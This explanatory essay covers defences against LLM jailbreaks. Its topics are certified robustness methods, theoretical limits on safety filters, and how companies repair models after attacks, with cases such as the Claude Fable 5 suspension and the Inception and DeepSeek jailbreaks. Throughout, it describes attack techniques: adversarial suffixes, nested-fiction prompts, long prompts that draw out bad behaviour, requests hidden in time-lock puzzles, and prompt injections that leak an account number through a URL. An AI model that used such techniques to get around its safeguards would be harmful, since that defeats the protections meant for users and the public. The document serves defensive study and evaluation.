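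*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a much larger gain for smoothing. On CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy was 81.0% for changes that add up to 3.0 across the picture, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method it compared. Changing all 3,072 values by 8 steps adds up to 96, so the certificate still covers only a narrow set of attacks. The method also replaces the network near each picture with a linear approximation, so the certificate is only as reliable as that approximation.

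### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) gives an even simpler proof for text. Attacks such as GCG often add a string of odd tokens to the end of a forbidden request. The paper's method, erase-and-check, removes the last token of the prompt, then the last two, and so on up to 20. A safety filter checks the full prompt and the 20 shortened versions, and the system refuses if the filter flags any of them.

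If the attacker's suffix has at most 20 tokens, one of those versions is the request without the suffix. So if the filter catches that version, the system catches the request with any suffix up to that length, however cleverly the suffix is designed.

The certified accuracy can therefore be measured without running an attack. Llama 2, used as the filter, caught 92% of harmful prompts that had no suffix, so the system catches at least 92% of them when any suffix of up to 20 tokens is added. A harmless prompt passes only if the filter accepts all 21 versions of it, and Kumar and colleagues found that 97% of harmless prompts passed. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of versions, independently of one another, the system would refuse 19% of harmless prompts. Versions of the same prompt are very similar, so these errors are unlikely to be independent.

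The number of checks needed depends on where the attacker can put the extra tokens. If they form one block anywhere in a 50-token prompt, about 1,000 checks are enough. If the attacker can scatter them, the system has to try every possible combination, which takes 20,876 checks for up to three tokens and more than 100 trillion for up to 20.

### Why rewording escapes

Smoothing and erase-and-check both protect a fixed input against a limited set of edits. An attacker who rewords a request doesn't need to stay within that set. With erase-and-check, they can look for a harmful request that the filter misses even without a suffix.

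Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, applied smoothing to jailbreaks by removing random parts of the prompt instead of adding noise. Their method cut the success rate of gradient attacks on Llama-3 from 84.2% to 1.2%. Its guarantee covers only a small number of changed tokens, and a simplified version of the method shows why. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens and each copy keeps 20 of them at random. If the attacker changes three tokens, 49% of the copies contain at least one changed token. Even if the result changes for all of those copies, the majority result stays the same if more than 99.2% of the copies originally agreed. With four changed tokens, 60% of the copies are affected and the guarantee no longer holds. It therefore doesn't cover rewording a request, which can change nearly all 100 tokens.

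*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested this limit with 100 publicly available jailbreaks written in ordinary language. Across six open models, the attacks succeeded on 13.33% of prompts with no defence and 13.16% with erase-and-check. The 13.16% figure was the same whether the procedure erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt, because there was no separate suffix to remove. For every prompt, the filter either passed all the versions or flagged them all. The attacks were static, and four of the six models refused all 100 without any defence, so the averages mainly reflect the other two. On one of those four, the attack success rate rose to 11% with erase-and-check. A filter that only blocks prompts can't make more attacks succeed, so some of the differences must be noise.

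### Guarantees that hold for any wording

A proof that covers rewording needs another way to describe the set of attacks. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins and Ekka, 2026) describes it by a classifier's activations. The toxic-text classifiers they tested turn a prompt into a list of numbers, its activations, and score it with a weighted sum of those numbers. Kezins and Ekka draw a box around the activations of known harmful prompts and compute the lowest score inside it. This is quick because the lowest score is always at the corner that combines the smallest value for each positive weight with the largest value for each negative weight. If the score at that corner still counts as harmful, so does the score at every other point in the box.

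None of the three classifiers passed for any box, although all had done well in ordinary tests. This is limited evidence of danger, because the corner of a box where a classifier fails may not match any prompt a person could write.

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, prove something about the answer, whatever the prompt. Their method, VALID, is for chatbots with a narrow job, such as answering health questions. It adds a small guide model, trained only on text about that subject, which never sees the user's prompt. The main model proposes an answer $y$ of $N$ tokens. The system accepts it only if the main model's probability for that answer is at most $2^{kN}$ times the guide's probability, $G(y)$. After $T$ rejected proposals, it declines to answer. For every prompt $x$, the probability of giving the answer $y$ is then at most

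$$2^{kN}\,T\,G(y)$$

The prompt $x$ does not appear in this bound, so no rewording or suffix can raise it. With $k = 2$, the main model's probability for each token can be at most four times the guide's. If the guide gives the tokens of an answer about tax fraud an average probability of 0.01 and one proposal is allowed, a particular ten-token answer has a probability of at most $0.04^{10}$, or about one in 100 trillion.

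But that bound covers only one exact answer. If 100 trillion ten-token answers about tax fraud each had the same bound, the bounds would add up to 1 and guarantee nothing. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can list every forbidden answer, and they check the bound on a finite collection instead. VALID therefore covers rewording of the question better than rewording of the answer. It also suits narrow chatbots much better than general assistants, whose guide would have to give a high probability to almost every kind of text.

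For agents, the strongest proofs concern what the surrounding software allows. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) considers agents that fix their plan before reading any untrusted text. It compares each agent with an imaginary one that follows the same plan but never obeys an injection. The real agent is relatively secure if an injection can't make it reveal anything the imaginary one wouldn't.

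Suppose an agent looks up a user's account number and then summarises an email that contains an instruction to open a web address with the account number in it. If the software withdraws the agent's ability to open web pages before it reads the email, nothing leaks even if the model tries to obey the instruction. Dongol gives a computer-checked proof that withdrawing every tool an injection could use, at the first untrusted text and for the rest of the task, makes any such plan relatively secure. Withdrawing the tools later isn't enough, because an injected call can happen first.

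The theorem holds even if the model obeys any injected instruction, so the wording of the injection doesn't matter. It assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call, that the moments when the model obeys are fixed in advance, and that the attacker can't observe timing. It doesn't cover harmful actions that leak nothing, or agents whose model chooses every step. The agent also loses useful abilities, since one that can't send messages after reading an email can't reply to it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) offers a more general approach, in which software labels every value by its source and tracks the labels through the agent's whole computation. Its machine-checked theorem proves limits on how untrusted data can influence the rest of the system, and one version holds even if the attacker chooses all the untrusted inputs.

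### Why detection is hardly easier than correction

Other theorems set limits on what any defence can achieve. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, shows that if computing time doesn't matter, building an image classifier that rejects attacked pictures is not much easier than building one that labels them correctly.

Suppose a detector labels a clean picture correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every version within a distance $\epsilon$ of it. Tramèr turns the detector into a classifier that never rejects and withstands changes of up to $\epsilon/2$. If the detector accepts the attacked picture, the classifier uses the detector's label. Otherwise, the classifier searches everything within $\epsilon/2$ of the attacked picture for a picture that the detector accepts. The search must succeed, because the clean picture is in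 that region and the detector accepts it. Any picture the search finds is at most $\epsilon/2 + \epsilon/2 = \epsilon$ from the clean one, so the detector labels it correctly.

The same factor of two appears in Hamming's codes, where a code that can detect four errors can instead repair two.

The theorem is useful for checking whether a detector's results are believable, though the search would take far too long on real pictures to be a practical way to build a classifier. One detector reportedly had at least 75% accuracy against changes of size 2.9. If so, by Tramèr's theorem, it could be turned into a slow classifier with 75% accuracy against changes of size 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30% accuracy. The results for 12 of the 14 detectors he examined implied similarly implausible classifiers. Most of their developers had tested them only against static attacks, and stronger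 attacks later broke several.

Certified defences fit the theorem closely. The best certified classifier he considered was provably right on 39% of CIFAR-10 pictures for changes of up to 4 steps, and a certified detector achieved 37% for changes of up to 8 steps. Adding a rejection option should therefore let a system tolerate changes about twice as large, but not much larger. The proof relies on distances that add up, and "within $\epsilon$" has no obvious equivalent for rewording a request, so the theorem doesn't show that text classifiers must fail.

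### Drawing out rare behaviour with a long prompt

Safety training usually makes harmful behaviour rare without removing it completely. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that a long enough prompt can bring it back. They treat the model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+$$

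The weight $\alpha$ of the bad part may be tiny. But if the prompt consists of sentences that are typical of the bad part, each one makes it more likely that the text comes from there. The model's next words then shift towards the bad part in the same way that evidence shifts a probability. If each sentence raises the logarithm of the odds by at least $\beta$ on average, the number of sentences needed is

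$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ sets how closely the model must match the bad part's behaviour.

With $\beta = 5$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, it takes a prompt of four sentences to bring out a bad part with a weight of one in a million. If that part is a million times rarer, the prompt needs only three more sentences. Generating 1,000 answers and choosing the best-behaved one adds fewer than two sentences to the prompt needed.

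Wolf and colleagues tested this on Llama 2. They fine-tuned a copy to behave badly, used it to write prompts, and gave them to the ordinary chat model. The chat model's behaviour deteriorated within a few sentences, roughly as the formula predicted. The test covered attitudes, such as being disagreeable or opposing immigration, so it provides little evidence about dangerous instructions.

The theorem also requires the model to contain a bad part that stays bad after any prompt and remains distinguishable from the good part however long the text gets, so a small probability of bad behaviour isn't enough. A model that always returned to good behaviour after a harmful opening of any length couldn't contain such a part, because prompting it with text from that part would elicit the bad behaviour. Whether the theorem applies therefore depends partly on the model's recovery probability, which a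 tester can measure. The bound on that probability described earlier doesn't settle whether the theorem applies, because it only compares a trained model with its teacher.

Even where the theorem applies, it gives the length of the prompt but not how hard it is to find. Wolf and colleagues could write their prompts because they had a badly behaved copy of the model, which someone attacking a commercial service usually wouldn't have. They suggest that limiting the length of prompts could help. The theorem also covers only the model, so a separate classifier could still block the answer.

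### Filters with less computing power than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some language models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones.

The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. In the standard version, the solver must square a number $t$ times, keeping only the remainder after division by $n$. The puzzle's maker can take a shortcut because they know the two prime factors of $n$. For example, if $n = 7 \times 11 = 77$ and the starting number is 2, ten squarings give $2^{1024}$. The maker knows that the remainders of powers of 2 repeat every 60 steps, and 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, so the answer is $2^4 = 16$. Anyone else has to do all ten squarings. Cryptographers believe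 that when the primes are huge and $t$ is large, a solver who doesn't know the factors cannot speed this up, even with many computers.

The attacker locks a harmful request with a puzzle that takes a long time to solve, which produces a string of random-looking bits. A text generator then uses those bits, instead of its usual random numbers, to choose the words of an innocent-looking prompt. The target model recovers the bits, solves the puzzle and follows the hidden request. A filter that doesn't have time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish the prompt from ordinary text.

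The model in the proof unpacks puzzles hidden in a shopping list because Ball and colleagues designed it to, and they accept that this behaviour may be contrived. Ordinary chatbots don't do this. The closest practical equivalent is a cipher that the chatbot can read and the filter can't, as in the attacks that also made Claude less capable.

Ball and colleagues' theorem about filtering answers rests on a stronger assumption, that the harm itself is hard to recognise in the text. This could be true of a complex business plan with a hidden flaw, but it is less likely for instructions that an attacker has to be able to read and follow. They conclude that safety needs access to the model's internals. Anthropic's probe has some of this access because it reads the activations, so the theorem doesn't rule it out or show that it works.

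*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) looked for this kind of limit in real models. As filters got more attempts to find a safe answer, the share of harmful answers fell and then levelled off above zero. But the study identified harm by keywords, so harmless answers containing those words could explain the remaining share.

### When an exact filter is possible

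A perfect filter would block every forbidden output and no permitted one. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove that, for a model that can produce any text, such a filter exists only if some algorithm can always decide whether a text breaks the rule.

A ban on a list of phrases meets this condition, but a ban on programs that delete a file doesn't. An attacker can take any program that leaves files alone and add a last line that deletes one. The new program deletes the file only if the original finishes. No algorithm can decide in every case whether a program finishes, so a filter for such a rule must make infinitely many mistakes.

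A filter can make infinitely many mistakes and still rarely fail in practice. If it is wrong about only one text of each length, a user might never meet a mistake. Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem sets no minimum error rate. The theorem also stops applying once outputs have a maximum length, because a finite list of forbidden texts would then be a perfect filter in principle. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible texts of 100 tokens, so nobody could write or search the list. The results of Ball and colleagues concern this gap between a filter that exists in principle and one that is practical to run.

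Enforcing a rule on actions can be much easier. Software that monitors a running program can block a command to delete a file when the program issues it, without predicting what the program will do. When a rule must hold without exception, Amer and colleagues recommend controlling the agent's actions directly. For rules about the meaning or effects of text, they recommend stating a tolerated error rate for a given kind of use and a given adversary, which someone then has to test.

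## Repairing the system after an attack is found

No test or proof covers every attack on a general-purpose chatbot, so some attacks will succeed after its release. The company that runs it then has to repair it. Repair is the slowest of the corrective loops, and each cycle has four steps:

1. The company detects an attack through its logs, an outside researcher or a news story.
2. Engineers reproduce the attack to find out which part of the system failed.
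3. They retrain the model or update a filter, which is usually quicker to replace.
4. They check that the attack and its close relatives now fail, and that harmless requests still get through.

If engineers check only the original attack, they have run a static test of their own repair.

### What decides the race

Let $R$ be the time from an attacker's first success to the fix, and $V$ the time the attacker then needs to find a variant that works. Over many cycles, the attacker has a working attack for a share

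$$\frac{R}{R+V}$$

of the time. $V$ depends on how far the fix generalises. If the attacker can devise one new variant a day, and the fix already blocks a share $g$ of them, finding one that works takes $1/(1-g)$ days on average. The table shows how much of the time the attacker has a working attack.

| Time to repair | Fix blocks no variants | Fix blocks 90% | Fix blocks 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 97% | 75% | 23% |
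| 7 days | 88% | 41% | 7% |
| 1 day | 50% | 9% | 1% |

A company that repairs its system within a week and blocks 90% of an attack's variants would gain about as much from cutting the repair time to a day as from raising the share of variants it blocks to 99%.

These figures apply only if the attacker starts looking for a variant after the fix. An attacker who has collected several unrelated attacks in advance can switch to another immediately. Using an attack rarely may also delay its detection, which makes $R$ longer.

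### Repair from a few observed attacks

*Rapid Response* (2024) tested how well a company could repair a system after seeing only a few jailbreaks. A language model first writes many variants of each observed jailbreak, a step called jailbreak proliferation. The most successful method, guard fine-tuning, then trains an input filter to block the variants.

Given one example of each attack strategy, guard fine-tuning cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on further attacks of the same kinds and more than 15 on unseen variants. Refusals of harmless requests rose modestly.

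A 15-fold reduction is comparable to blocking 93% of variants in the toy model. If repairs take a week, the attacker would still have a working attack about a third of the time. The benchmark starts from jailbreaks that the company has already observed, so it leaves out the time needed to detect them. It also doesn't measure how long an attacker who can probe the repaired filter would take to get past it.

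### New attacks on repaired Go programs

An adversarial program beat KataGo, a superhuman program for the board game Go, by luring it into forming a ring of stones and then capturing the ring. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) later trained new attackers against systems that had already been repaired.

Such a weakness should be easy to repair in Go. On average, the programs play far better than any human, and the game is adversarial by nature. A Go program also has no equivalent of over-refusal, since it can get better against an attacker without getting worse against other opponents.

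The study tested three repairs: training KataGo on hand-made positions from the ring attack, alternating between training an attacker and training the defender over several rounds, and replacing KataGo's network with a vision transformer, which has a different internal design. Some of the repaired programs withstood the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three.

One of these attackers won with a slight variant of its original strategy, after extra training that took 8% of the computation used for the defence. At that ratio, an attacker could train 12 new variants with the computation used for one repair. Most of the other reliable attacks also used rings, so the programs apparently learned from the repairs to handle particular rings but not rings in general.

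The Go attackers could play as many games as they liked against the repaired program. An attacker probing a commercial chatbot may lose the account before finding an attack that works, which makes $V$ longer.

Later evidence from language models shows progress on known attacks. 0DIN, which collects jailbreaks from outside researchers, found that 130 entries in its catalogue worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The Fable 5 count is probably too low, because Anthropic suspended the model before 0DIN had finished. The catalogue is also a fixed set of attacks, and adaptive searches have since broken both Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.

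Developers have also started to automate the repair loop. Fast Feed's *A fundamental flaw leaves LLMs strikingly vulnerable to attack*, a repost of an MIT Technology Review article, describes GPT-Red, an OpenAI model that finds weaknesses in other models. Developers then train a new model to resist those attacks and similar ones. Jasmine Cui, an independent researcher, objects that this amounts to giving the model a list of things not to do, and no list is exhaustive. The Go results support her. An incomplete list could still be enough if the model generalises from it, but *Rapid Response* found much weaker protection against variants outside the list.

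### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The repair of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is unusually well documented, although mostly by Anthropic itself.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public. Selected partners get Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. |
| 12 June | The US government bars foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic suspends both for everyone. |
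| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for some US organisations. |
| 30 June | The government lifts its controls. |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a new classifier. |

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned the models off for everyone.

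The directive cited national security. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same day, that the letter gave no details of the concern. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76* describes the concern as the models' cybersecurity abilities, and notes that the safeguards were supposed to block their use. According to The Executive Brief's *White House tells Anthropic to block jailbreaks for Fable 5 release*, which summarises reporting by WIRED, officials treated resistance to jailbreaks as a condition of release. Security experts doubted that any company could rule out jailbreaks, and Anthropic had warned at launch that perfect resistance was probably impossible.

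The main dispute was over how much attackers could gain from the jailbreak. Anthropic called it narrow and found in tests that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak gave attackers only what they could already get from other models.

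Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but some outsiders agreed. Katie Moussouris, a cybersecurity expert who had seen the report, pointed out that defenders routinely ask a model to fix bugs, explain the fix and write tests for it. "That is not a guardrail bypass," she wrote, as quoted on Willison's software blog (2026). She thought Anthropic couldn't remove this ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs. Willison feared that officials would ban any model that helps people secure their code.

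Anthropic's account is weakened by its first statement, which described only the identification of minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic mentioned the exploit code only in the later one. It has since published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should stop, which includes developing exploits. The demonstration therefore seems to have been a real failure of the safeguards, even if it did little to help an attacker.

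Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

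The 99% figure applies to one known technique, and Anthropic gave no figure for variants or for the extra false alarms. When the classifier blocks a request, the system passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own tests. The repair therefore probably made little difference to what someone could learn with this technique. The repair's value depends on whether it also stops related attacks that would draw out abilities only Fable 5 has.

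The Algorithmic Bridge, a commentary newsletter, criticised the repair because tighter safeguards make the model less capable and less reliable for users. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to analyse and approve the model. According to the Center for AI Safety, Lutnick also wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, collaborate on future releases and notify the government of malicious activity.

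In a separate dispute, a pseudonymous jailbreaker called Pliny posted what he presented as a bypass of Fable 5. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that Anthropic said some of the outputs didn't come from Fable 5 and others contained only public information. Anthropic also said that getting a model to drop a refusal is not enough to count as a real jailbreak, which has to defeat the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something dangerous.

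### Bug bounties and account bans

A company can shorten $R$ by learning of an attack before anyone uses it for harm. A bug bounty pays outsiders to report weaknesses privately. After the suspension, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a bug-reporting platform, for researchers to submit cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It also announced a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. Bounties help only if someone acts on the reports, and a researcher may prefer to publish or sell an attack.

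Account bans don't require retraining, so they can take effect much sooner than a new classifier. But a ban stops only one attacker and leaves the weakness in place for others. Bans also depend on monitoring across queries, and investigators need stored data to review, so Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5. Anthropic acknowledges that this policy hurts its relations with customers.

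Bans are most useful when many people depend on a few accounts. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, July 2026) reported that a Russian-speaking actor known as Trim built a commercial hacking tool on jailbroken Claude models. If such a tool runs through its maker's accounts, banning those accounts cuts off every customer until the maker opens new ones. Fixing the jailbreak would also stop anyone else who had discovered it from using it.

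### Grading how serious a jailbreak is

A company that receives many reports has to decide which to repair first. Software engineers use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), but the AI industry had no equivalent when the government suspended Fable 5. Anthropic then published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity. Its levels run from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers add up scores on four axes:

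| Axis | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Greatly speeds up the work of experts | Adds nothing to existing tools |
| Breadth | Works on many targets or kinds of attack | Works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | Works within one or two tries | Takes skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | Already public | Takes months of specialist work to find |

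A jailbreak with no capability gain is rated level 0, whatever its other scores are. Otherwise, the total of its scores sets a minimum level. Reviewers can raise the level, for example if no quick fix exists, but they can't lower it. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had got a model to find the flaw before anyone else could. The same jailbreak would score 0 for capability gain today because every scanner detects the flaw.

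Amazon's finding would probably also score 0, since many other models could do the same. That fits Anthropic's view of the case, but Anthropic drafted the scale after the dispute, and the result can depend on which models a reviewer chooses for comparison. Measuring only the gain over existing tools also means that the same jailbreak scores lower as widely available models improve, even though attackers as a group can do more damage.

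In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), the system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, and closely resembles Anthropic's draft. A shared scale would help governments and companies discuss findings in the same terms. Companies would still need independent reviewers to keep them from underrating their own failures.

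### Jailbreaks that survive a repair

*Anthropic* (2026), a December article on the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr, described a jailbreak that still worked on Claude after Anthropic had marked it "resolved". The claim comes from a security researcher, via the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. In July, he and colleagues at CERT, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, had described seven jailbreaks. Two worked on Claude, and he reported both to Anthropic. A few days before the company's stock market launch, he retried one of the two, called Inception, with the same prompts, and it worked again.

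Inception was first disclosed before July. CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) credits David Kuzsmar with reporting it. CERT notified Anthropic on 6 March 2025 and published its note 50 days later. If the December test used the same jailbreak, Anthropic had known about it for about 20 months by then.

The Inception jailbreak asks a model to imagine one fictional scenario inside another. CERT listed eight affected services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and rated the jailbreak as low in severity on its own. Some companies changed their services to block it. Anthropic gave CERT no statement. DeepSeek replied that this was a traditional jailbreak and not an architectural flaw, but users could get dangerous instructions either way.

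The December claim rests on one person's test, but if it is correct, Anthropic missed a simple check. A company can save every attack prompt that has worked and run them all against each new model. This wouldn't catch variants, but it would show when a fix had never worked or hadn't carried over to a later model.

A company needs to repair its older models for as long as it sells them, because an attacker can choose the weakest one available. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in October, in *Claude will tell you how to manipulate an election*, that a long conversation had led Claude Opus 4.6 to produce an 11-page plan for discouraging Americans from voting. Anthropic had released several newer models by then.

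DeepSeek's models show a similar failure. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, sent harmful requests to DeepSeek-V4-Pro through the company's official service. The model refused every plain request. They then tried a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for the earlier DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked unchanged every time and took about 15 minutes of an attacker's time. Two attacks of their own, which took 45 and 150 minutes, succeeded 99.6% of the time. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

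DeepSeek could add a filter to its own service, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro has public weights, so anyone who has downloaded them can run the model without the filter. Releasing a retrained version wouldn't change existing copies either. DeepSeek has no way to repair those copies, so a jailbreak that works on them will keep working. Struppek and colleagues report weaknesses to the developer when a repair is possible and share the others with the wider community. Privately warning the developer about a model that people have already downloaded can improve only the next release.
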